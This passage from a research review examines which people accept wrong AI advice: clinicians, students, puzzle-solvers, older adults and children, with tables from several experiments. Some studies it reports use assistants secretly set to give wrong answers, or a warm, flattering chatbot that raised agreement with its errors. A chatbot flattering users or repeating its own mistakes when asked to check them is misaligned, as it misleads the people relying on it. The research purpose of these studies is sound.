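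The study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. With 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant, and each student's overreliance score came from only six problems. The students also rated their own programming, so those ratings may partly measure confidence, as self-ratings of AI literacy do. None of the other characteristics measured before the task, including AI literacy and need for cognition, predicted overreliance either.

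The medical studies may have found a different pattern because their advice was harder to check. A student who understands loops can read a suggested solution and see why it works, so knowledge helps them recognise good advice. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a shadow on a scan often has only the same scan and their own judgement to go on. If so, experts would reject more good advice when the AI gives only a verdict, and less when it gives something they can test. None of these studies compared the two situations directly.

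### Broad expertise and familiarity with the task

Microsoft's guidance lists little domain expertise and little familiarity with the task as separate risks, and the medical evidence gives some support for separating them. In the 2024 wound study, nurses agreed with 39.4% of the wrong recommendations and physicians with 37.5%, a difference of about 2 percentage points, while people with and without wound care training differed by about 17 points. A physician who rarely looks at chronic wounds may have little advantage over a nurse who dresses them every day.

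After the researchers accounted for training and the other factors, however, physicians agreed with wrong advice about 9 points less than nurses. Those averages most likely hid this difference because more of the nurses had wound care certificates. General medical education may therefore have helped too, but preparation for the specific task seems to have helped at least as much.

The mammogram experiment also suggests this. All its participants were radiologists, but the groups differed in experience. Experience is an imperfect measure of familiarity, though, because two radiologists with ten years' practice may have read very different numbers of mammograms.

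Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, compared these influences with the AI's. They analysed 1,338 decisions about wound images by 223 physicians and nurses, and estimated how each factor changed the odds of a right answer. The last column applies each odds ratio to a person who would otherwise be right half the time.

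| Factor | Odds ratio | Chance of a right answer rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI recommendation instead of a wrong one | 10.0 | 91% |
| High unaided accuracy | 2.44 | 71% |
| Longer work experience | 1.89 | 65% |
| Relevant formal qualification | 1.40 | 58% |

Profession had no significant effect this time. Whether the AI was right mattered more than any single characteristic of the clinician. It also mattered more than accuracy, experience and qualification together, which would make the odds about 6.5 times higher if their effects simply combined. These odds ratios describe accuracy across right and wrong recommendations together, so they do not show how much each characteristic protects a clinician from wrong advice.

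### Doubting advice and still following it

Experts may be sceptical of AI and still accept its mistakes. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when it was labelled as AI, but wrong advice made the physicians less accurate under either label.

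One explanation is that rating advice and using it are different tasks. A radiologist can think poorly of AI in general, yet a particular suggestion can still draw their eye to a shadow and make one diagnosis seem more likely. Wrong advice from a human expert also reduced accuracy, so the errors may come less from deference to machines than from starting with a suggested answer.

The reverse can happen among physicians with less expertise in the task. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) used the same materials, but the advice was always right. These physicians rated the advice about the same whether or not it was labeled as coming from AI, but their diagnoses were more accurate when it was. They seem to have followed AI advice more readily without thinking much better of it.

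### Omission errors and learning from experience

Expertise may do less to prevent omission errors, but most of these experiments could not detect them. The aneurysm study, for example, shows that very experienced readers could look at a spot the AI had marked and dismiss it, but not whether they would find an aneurysm it had left unmarked.

There is some reason to doubt that expertise prevents over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of older automation found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice did not overcome it. Knowing what a tumour looks like will not help a radiologist who searches the unmarked parts of a scan less carefully because the software is usually thorough. Experience with a reliable system could even make this worse, by giving the radiologist good reason to expect that unmarked areas are clear.

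*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion and never connects it with the patient's poor outcome gains experience with AI without getting better at spotting its next mistake. Years in a job are therefore a weaker sign that someone is protected against over-reliance than practice with prompt feedback on mistakes.

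Researchers could test omission errors directly by giving beginners and experts scans in which the software has missed some tumours. Each reader would also need to examine comparable scans without the software. If experts missed more tumours with the software than without it, their expertise would not have protected them, even if they still found more than the beginners did.

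## Trust, thinking style and self-confidence

People who trust AI more tend to accept more of its mistakes, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or do well on intelligence tests tend to accept fewer. Trust has the largest effect in the experiments that compare these characteristics, but how researchers measured trust makes this result less certain. Self-confidence is harder to assess because confidence in their own answers may make people reject AI advice, while confidence with technology may make them use it more.

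### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

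Participants with access to AI could consult ChatGPT within the survey as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to ChatGPT.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
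| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The assistant therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 14 when it was wrong (15 in the paper's abstract). These averages include the puzzles for which participants never opened the assistant, almost half of the total. When participants opened the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

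Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But some participants would have given the same wrong answer alone, because it was the obvious one. People without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Assuming that those who opened the assistant would have done equally well without it, the assistant changed at least 56% of the answers that would otherwise have differed from its own. The true figure could be lower if people mostly opened the assistant for puzzles they could not solve.

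After the puzzles, participants answered short questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The table uses data from all three experiments to show what Shaw and Nave found for people who scored one standard deviation higher on each measure.

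| Characteristic | Gap in accuracy between right and wrong AI (odds ratio) | Accepting a wrong answer instead of correcting it (odds ratio) | Chance of accepting it, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 2.81 | 4.36 | 81% |
| Need for cognition | 0.83 | 0.46 | 32% |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.69 | 0.37 | 27% |

The first column of figures shows how closely people's accuracy depended on the assistant's. An odds ratio above 1 means that people with higher scores gained more from the assistant's right answers and lost more from its wrong ones. Need for cognition had only a small effect on this dependence, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.98.

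The second column covers only puzzles for which people opened the assistant and it was wrong. It partly measures skill at the puzzles, because someone who distrusted the assistant's answer but could not find the right one did not count as correcting it. This probably makes fluid intelligence look more protective against overreliance than it is.

### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. The third, with 450 participants, paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The last two columns of the table cover only people who used the assistant at least twice.

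| Condition | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No incentive or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Incentive and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every column, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. It did not clearly make people more willing to follow the assistant. They followed 72.3% of its wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it. But people under time pressure rarely had time to work out the right answer instead. In the combined data, those who opened the assistant when it was wrong corrected it 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all conditions. Time pressure also did not change how strongly trust predicted following the assistant.

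Incentives and feedback helped people tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Among those who opened the assistant, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of right answers they followed rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. Their sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure used earlier for AI literacy lessons, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy helped much less. One likely reason is that people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, but can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. The feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment may also have mattered, because it showed participants that the assistant made mistakes. Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Few people outside a laboratory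 learn within seconds whether a chatbot's answer was right.

Motivation reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it. Even with incentives and feedback, regular users of an assistant that gave wrong answers got 40.6% of the puzzles right, compared with the 64.2% that participants got right without it.

### What trust does to good and bad advice

Trust leads people to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, as Yazan and colleagues found in their chatbot experiment. A rise of one standard deviation in trust doubled the odds that a participant would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, and multiplied them by 1.7 when it was right. In signal detection terms, trust mostly affected people's bias towards accepting advice and had little effect on their ability to tell good advice from bad.

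Whether this helps or harms someone depends on how often the AI is right. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with unlimited time who used the assistant at most once got 51.5% of the puzzles right. At the accuracy rates in the table, regular users would do better than them if the assistant were right more than about 52% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and regular users behaved the same way, they would get about 74% right. They would still accept most of its wrong answers, but would see fewer of them.

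Trust also affected how people checked answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants with more trust were more likely to send further messages to the chatbot that had given them the answer, and much less likely to visit websites other than AI tools. One standard deviation more trust cut the odds of visiting such websites by a factor of about 15. For example, a user who doubts a chatbot's legal citation might ask it whether the case is real. The chatbot may repeat its mistake, even though asking it feels like checking.

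However, both research teams measured trust after the task. Participants who had followed the AI without noticing its mistakes may have reported more trust because of it, so some of the association could come from reliance increasing trust. Measuring trust before participants saw any advice would be a stronger test. The questionnaires are also imperfect. Both teams took items from a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automated systems, and Scharowski, Wintersberger and Brühlmann (2024) note that researchers have had to borrow trust questionnaires that haven't been validated for AI.

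### Trust in AI generally and trust in one system

Researchers disagree about whether a general readiness to trust technology (dispositional trust) matters more than trust in the particular system (situational trust). *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review that considered a predisposition to trust the strongest user characteristic behind automation bias. But a person with this predisposition might still distrust a system that has just made an obvious mistake.

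Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how the two types of trust are related. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. Dermatologists with a greater propensity to trust technology tended to trust the system more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more (indirect effect 0.024, 95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.042). Dispositional trust therefore seems to have affected reliance through situational trust. *Knowing About Knowing* also reports that people's general propensity to trust strongly influenced their trust in a particular AI system.

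The dermatologists relied on the AI very little. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched in 82 of 569 cases (14%). The advice raised their accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. The paper reports an effect size of 4.5 standard deviations for this gain, but its other statistics imply about 0.2. Some of these dermatologists may have over-relied on the AI because they trusted it, but underreliance was by far the more common error.

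In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran an experiment with real financial stakes and found that just knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves and others. They did so without first building up trust in a particular system, which suggests that they already had expectations of AI before the experiment.

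These results conflict less than they appear to. A general belief that AI is reliable could make people highly trusting of a system they have just started using, and that trust could lead them to follow its advice. Klingbeil and colleagues varied what people knew about the source of the advice, while Küper and colleagues compared people with different levels of trust. Neither result shows that dispositional trust matters apart from its effect on trust in the system. Dispositional trust probably matters most before users have seen much of what a system gets right and wrong.

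A chatbot's tone can also affect how readily people accept its answers, whatever their disposition. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030), but it did not change how often they checked its answers. Whether they checked depended far more on their own habits and trust than on the chatbot's tone.

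Yazan and colleagues stress that the chatbot's warmth significantly increased agreement only with its wrong answers. But the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large (0.66 versus 0.72) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned its tone when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it, which suggests that few noticed the effect.

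### Need for cognition and intelligence

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, could plausibly raise or lower reliance. In the checking model, people with a high need for cognition find checking less of a burden, so they should accept fewer wrong answers. Küper and colleagues predicted that such people would trust and rely on AI more. They cited earlier research in which people with a high need for cognition were more likely to use expert advice instead of their own mental shortcuts. People who enjoy thinking might see AI advice as more information to consider.

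Shaw and Nave's results suggest that a high need for cognition protects people partly by making them consult AI less. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had about a third lower odds of opening the assistant and 1.86 times the odds of answering correctly when it was wrong. But among those who opened it, people with a higher need for cognition were not clearly less likely to follow it (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51). The second experiment gave a similarly unclear result. Only the combined data showed that people with a higher need for cognition corrected more of the assistant's mistakes, and that measure also depends on skill at the puzzles.

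If people with a high need for cognition are protected because they choose to work alone, they may lose much of that protection in workplaces where the AI's advice appears automatically. In the small study by Pitts and colleagues, where programming students always saw the chatbot's recommendation, need for cognition did not predict overreliance.

Trust separated users from non-users more clearly than need for cognition or fluid intelligence did. In the second experiment, people who used the assistant at least twice had an average trust score of 4.44, compared with 3.45 for the rest. Their need for cognition was only slightly lower (3.36 compared with 3.57), and their fluid intelligence was almost the same. Shaw and Nave appear to have counted the same person several times when testing these differences, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The difference in trust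 is probably too large for this to explain it.

Fluid intelligence had a stronger effect than need for cognition in the first experiment. Among people who opened the assistant, each additional standard deviation of intelligence cut the odds of following a wrong answer to about a quarter. In the second experiment, intelligence did not predict whether people followed the assistant. But that analysis combined right and wrong answers, so accepting more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones could cancel out.

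The first experiment also measured need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People who scored higher had about twice the odds of adopting the assistant's answer after opening it. The evidence is thin, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.05 to 4.25 and the later experiments left out this questionnaire.

### Interfaces that make people think first

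If some people accept wrong answers because they would rather not think, an interface could make them think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to do this in *To Trust or to Think*. As He, Kuiper and Gadiraju describe them in *Knowing About Knowing*, one showed the AI's advice only when users asked for it, another asked users to decide before seeing it, and the third made them wait. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did.

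Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with a higher need for cognition benefited more, so the people who most need encouragement to think seem to gain the least from it. Someone who dislikes effortful thinking can wait through a delay without working on the problem, or guess when required to enter a first answer. An interface of this kind could reduce average overreliance while widening the difference between people with high and low need for cognition.

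A more recent study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately with people who had to submit their own decision first. It found no evidence that deciding first reduced overreliance. This does not overturn the earlier finding, which also covered delays and advice on request, but it suggests that making people commit to an answer is not enough to make them examine the AI's answer carefully.

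The incentives and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment worked differently, by giving people a reason to think and showing them when they had been wrong. Shaw and Nave did not report whether people with a low need for cognition benefited as much as others. If those people did, feedback would be a better way to help them than a compulsory pause.

### Overrating one's own skill

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested whether people who overrate their own ability reject more AI advice, including good advice. The 249 participants answered logical reasoning questions before and after seeing advice from an AI. In the first set of six questions, the AI was right on four and wrong on two. Participants then estimated how many they had answered correctly, and the researchers grouped them by comparing this estimate with their actual score.

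| Self-assessment | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 45% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer much less often than the others. They accepted correct advice less than half as often as people who judged themselves accurately. On this evidence, overconfidence leads mainly to underreliance. It did not clearly protect people from wrong advice, but each participant saw only two wrong answers from the AI in this set, too few to measure this reliably.

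The way the researchers formed the groups probably exaggerates these differences. They compared each participant's estimated score with their actual score after seeing the AI's advice, so accepting good advice made someone less likely to count as overconfident. Suppose two people each have three right answers at first and estimate a final score of four. One accepts the AI's correct advice on two more questions, scores five and counts as underconfident. The other rejects it, scores three and counts as overconfident. A fairer test would compare people's estimates with their scores before they saw any advice.

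The same problem affects a tutorial the researchers tested as a remedy. Some participants worked through four more questions with feedback that showed their mistakes and that the AI could be wrong. Afterwards, they estimated their scores more accurately. Accuracy on the questions rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, although this could be due to chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves.

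He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. People who score unusually high or low on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six. The researchers had selected the groups partly by their scores, so both groups would probably have moved towards the average even without a tutorial. When they compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant difference in performance or reliance.

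Confidence in a particular answer may work differently from overrating one's general skill. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who were more confident in their final answer were less likely to have agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong, but those who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to have done so. Familiarity may make a plausible wrong answer easier to believe, and people may be confident in a final answer because they checked it.

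Using AI can raise people's confidence, so confidence measured after a task is a poor guide to how confident someone was beforehand. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with the AI assistant rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall when they had received more wrong answers. Fernandes and colleagues found a link between AI literacy and overestimated scores, but it is open to a similar doubt because their participants also judged their performance after using AI.

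### Confidence with technology

Confidence with computers is different from confidence in one's own reasoning, and may encourage people to rely on AI. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. They asked how much the students trusted and used generative AI in their coursework, and about three habits of thought: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically.

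Students who trusted AI more used it more (standardised coefficient 0.64), and students who used it more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand (−0.21). A coefficient of −0.66 means that students one standard deviation higher in AI use scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower in reflection.

Students who were more enthusiastic about technology, more tolerant of risk and more confident in their ability to use computers (computer self-efficacy) were more prone to this disengagement. Choudhuri and colleagues had not expected this, since science and engineering courses often value these traits. In their model, the traits affect how much students use AI, and heavier use goes with less engagement. A student who enjoys trying new tools may hand more work to them. Earlier experience with generative AI did not protect students from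 disengaging.

This survey used self-reports from a single point in time, so it cannot show that AI use weakened anyone's thinking. Students who dislike reflection may use AI more because it spares them the effort. Shaw and Nave's results fit that explanation, because people with a low need for cognition opened the assistant more often. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use could weaken habits of thought, and that weaker habits could in turn lead to more use. Researchers would have to follow the same students over time to test this.

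The survey also did not measure whether students accepted wrong answers. A student who reflects less on coursework may be more likely to miss a chatbot's mistake, but a heavy user could still be good at spotting errors in the tasks they give it. Researchers could test this by giving students with high and low computer self-efficacy the same wrong answers and recording how many each group accepted.

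## Age, gender, education, culture and habits of use

Age, gender, education and nationality are weak predictors of who accepts wrong AI output. Few experiments compare groups on this, and where groups differ, the cause may be a related factor such as training, trust in AI or never having used it. Habits of use may matter more. People who never learn of a chatbot's mistakes have little reason to become more careful, and relying on AI may weaken the skills they need to catch its errors.

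### Older and younger adults

In the 2024 wound study, Kücking and colleagues found almost no difference by age. Participants aged 40 or over agreed with 39.9% of the wrong recommendations, and younger ones with 37.6%. After the researchers accounted for training, unaided accuracy and other factors, age had no detectable effect (p = 0.991). The participants were nurses and physicians, so the result may not hold for people in their seventies and eighties.

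Older people relied on AI less in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment on AI advice. Each extra year of age lowered the chance of following the advice by 0.36 percentage points, or about 14 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Being 10 points more confident in a first answer, on a 100-point scale, lowered it about as much as being 14 years older. These figures cover both good and bad advice, so older participants may have avoided some errors, missed some good advice, or both.

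Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found hints of the opposite. They asked 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28 about two moral dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Each participant then read aloud an argument by ChatGPT against their own answer and answered again. When the dilemma involved pulling a switch to divert a trolley, 39% of the older participants and 23% of the younger ones reversed their answer. When it involved pushing a man off a footbridge, the figures were 41% and 32%. The overall difference in reversals was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

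The groups also differed in experience with AI. Only 9 of the 74 older participants had ever used a large language model, compared with 47 of the 56 students. Just 18 people were either old and experienced or young and inexperienced, too few to separate the effect of age from that of unfamiliarity. Age still predicted reversals in the switch dilemma after Tamura and colleagues adjusted for experience and IQ. But IQ is scored relative to people of the same age, so this adjustment did not account for the students' higher raw scores on nine of the ten ability tests. Trust in AI explains little here, since it was similar in both groups and did not predict who changed their mind.

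Moral dilemmas also have no right answer, so a person who changes their mind has not over-relied. Some participants might have answered differently the second time without any argument from ChatGPT, and the study had no control group to measure how many.

Surveys of trust do not settle which generation is more at risk. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 American adults a simulated chatbot's answers about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least and rated its answers as less accurate than older groups did. Earlier studies they list had mixed results. For example, younger people trusted voice assistants more than older people did, but trusted self-driving cars less. Lower trust may well lead young adults to accept fewer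 errors, but participants in the 2026 study only rated answers and did not have to act on them.

### Children and teenagers

In Puppart and Aru's study, Estonian students accepted about half of ChatGPT's wrong answers to puzzles. No adults took part, so the study does not show that teenagers over-rely on AI more than adults do.

Studies of younger children provide more evidence on how they judge a chatbot than on how many errors they accept. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) describes pupils who tested a chatbot with questions they could already answer. One seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex was, among other things, and decided from the correct replies that the chatbot was a credible source. This test is sensible but flawed, because the facts a child already knows are often the well-known ones that a chatbot is most likely to get right. The chatbot can pass the test and still get the child's next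 homework question wrong.

In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), many of the Chinese middle-school students blamed wrong answers on how they had used the chatbot and tried to write better prompts. Better prompts can help, but students who see every error as their own fault have little reason to doubt the next answer. Most of the students also said they understood AI fairly well, which the researchers thought was an overestimate based on superficial exposure.

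Children may also mean something different by trust. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), some children called a chatbot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do, even though they had built it to give wrong answers. Asking those children whether they trusted the chatbot would not reveal whether they believed it.

Direct tests of whether children aged 8 to 10 check AI answers are very small. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) gave partly correct AI suggestions to 12 children, four for each of three styles of AI agent. The study is too small to estimate how often children in general accept a wrong answer, though it can show how particular children check one.

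### Gender

In the wound study by Kücking and colleagues, women agreed with 34% of the wrong recommendations and men with 44%. About 8 percentage points of that gap remained after the researchers accounted for profession, training, unaided accuracy and other factors (95% confidence interval 1 to 15). They had not expected a difference. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country aircraft experiment, however, women changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often than men after advice from an AI.

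These findings can both be true, because switching to the AI's answer is sometimes the right decision. Suppose Anna and Ben each disagree with an AI on ten questions, and the AI is right on five. Anna switches on four of the questions where the AI is right and one where it is wrong. Ben switches on two of each. Anna switches more often, five times to Ben's four, but accepts only one wrong answer, while Ben accepts two.

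Women in the aircraft experiment also switched 3.4 points more often after advice from a human analyst, so they seem to have been slightly more open to advice of any kind. The analysis in the wound study covers only wrong recommendations, so women may have rejected more of the right ones too. Neither study shows that one gender is better at telling good AI advice from bad.

Other research finds no gender difference. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* reports none in reliance on advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to rate 15 chatbot answers to health questions, five of them inaccurate. The share who thought an inaccurate answer was accurate ranged from 11% for one about heartburn to 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision. Gender, age, self-rated health literacy and past use of chatbots for medical advice did not predict how much people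 trusted the answers. However, the analysis combined trust in accurate and inaccurate answers, so a group that trusted the accurate ones more and the inaccurate ones less than everyone else could have appeared average.

### Education, country and language

More educated people switched slightly more often after AI advice in the aircraft experiment. Each step up a six-level education scale was associated with 0.7 points more switching, or 3.5 points from bottom to top. As with gender, this could mean they accepted more good advice, more bad advice or both.

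Horowitz and Kahn's experiment covered nine countries, but it does not show whether people in some countries over-rely on AI more than people in others. They adjusted for country so that they could compare people within each one, and did not report results for each country. The 27-country comparison by Tully and colleagues measured how receptive people were to AI, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

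Comparing users across countries is also difficult because different kinds of people use AI in each. In an analysis of how people use its chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) notes that use in some poorer countries looks more complex than in richer ones. Where few people have adopted AI, most users are early adopters, who often use it for technical work. A study that recruited chatbot users in two countries might therefore compare programmers in one with the general public in the other, and researchers could mistake the resulting difference for a cultural one.

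People who use AI in a second language may have trouble checking its output. They might know the subject well but miss a small change in wording that reverses the meaning of a contract clause. They might also find a chatbot's fluent text more convincing than their own. But someone who can ask the same question in two languages has an extra way to catch an inconsistency.

Some disabilities can prevent people from checking an AI's answer against the evidence. A blind person who asks a chatbot to describe a photograph cannot compare the description with the picture. In the simple model of checking, their chance of spotting an error (d) would be close to zero unless they had another source, such as a sighted friend or a second description tool. A lesson on how language models fail would help little. These are predictions from the model, not experimental results, but they suggest considering what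 a person can check before which group they belong to.

### What a group label hides

Even a real difference between groups predicts little about any one person. The gender gap in the wound study was 10 points, while individual scores within each gender typically varied by about 24 points around the average. If the scores followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen man would have accepted more wrong recommendations than a randomly chosen woman about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gender gap. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so some of that spread is luck. The true overlap between men and women is probably smaller, but still large.

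A hospital that gave extra supervision only to men would miss many of the people who needed it. Asking about wound care training would work better, because training made a bigger difference and the hospital can provide it.

Calling a group vulnerable can also lead to the wrong remedy. If the older participants in the trolley study changed their minds because ChatGPT was new to them, some practice might help. Calling them vulnerable because of their age suggests that nothing would help, and it could lead a company to withhold a useful tool from people who would have used it well.

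### Whether experience teaches caution

People can learn from an AI's mistakes only if they find out about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 deliberately hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability. In a trial run, 90 students choosing between two options for each question averaged 47% accuracy but 64% confidence. People who do no better than chance without knowing it are unlikely to notice when an assistant misleads them. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they earned money for accuracy and learned at once whether each answer was right.

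Records of real use are more encouraging, but they do not measure overreliance. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier handed over whole tasks less often than newer users and worked back and forth with Claude more. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 4 points after adjustment for task, model, country and type of use.

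However, Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a wrong answer that neither it nor the user noticed could count as a success. The study also compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before six months, and Anthropic points out that early users may have been more skilled from the start.

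Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seem to delegate more to it as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives figures from another Anthropic study.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without step-by-step approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

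Resilient Cyber's interpretation of the figures is that experienced users may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. But someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions does not prove that experienced users are more watchful overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons for the wider trend towards autonomy. The figures do not show how many of the agent's mistakes each group let through.

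Length of use is therefore a poor measure of what people have learned. A programmer whose code fails a test finds the error within minutes, but someone who asks a chatbot about history may never learn that the answer was wrong. Experience did not protect the students surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues from disengaging, and coursework may often be more like the history example.

### How using AI can change the user

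Using an AI system may change people's persistence and skill, which researchers usually treat as fixed characteristics. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, and could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

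The table shows how people did on those last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying. Together with exclusions for failing an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left a stronger comparison group. The second experiment instead used an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant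 (p = 0.019), while the gap in skipping was not (p = 0.239). In the reading experiment, both gaps were significant.

Part of the drop may come from missed practice. People without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems themselves, while many of those with AI had not. Missing that practice would still matter to a student, but it is different from losing an ability they already had.

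Later performance also varied with how people said they had used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had it. Neither of the last two groups relied on AI, so the 37 were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the start, in ways that three easy opening questions did not reveal.

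The assistant in these experiments was there to give correct answers, so they did not test overreliance. They are still relevant because a person who gives up sooner is less likely to finish a tedious check, and a person with less practice is less likely to spot an error. In the checking model, the effort of checking (c) would rise and the chance of finding a mistake (d) would fall. The sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over months. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them partly reduced the harm.

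### Distress and emotional attachment

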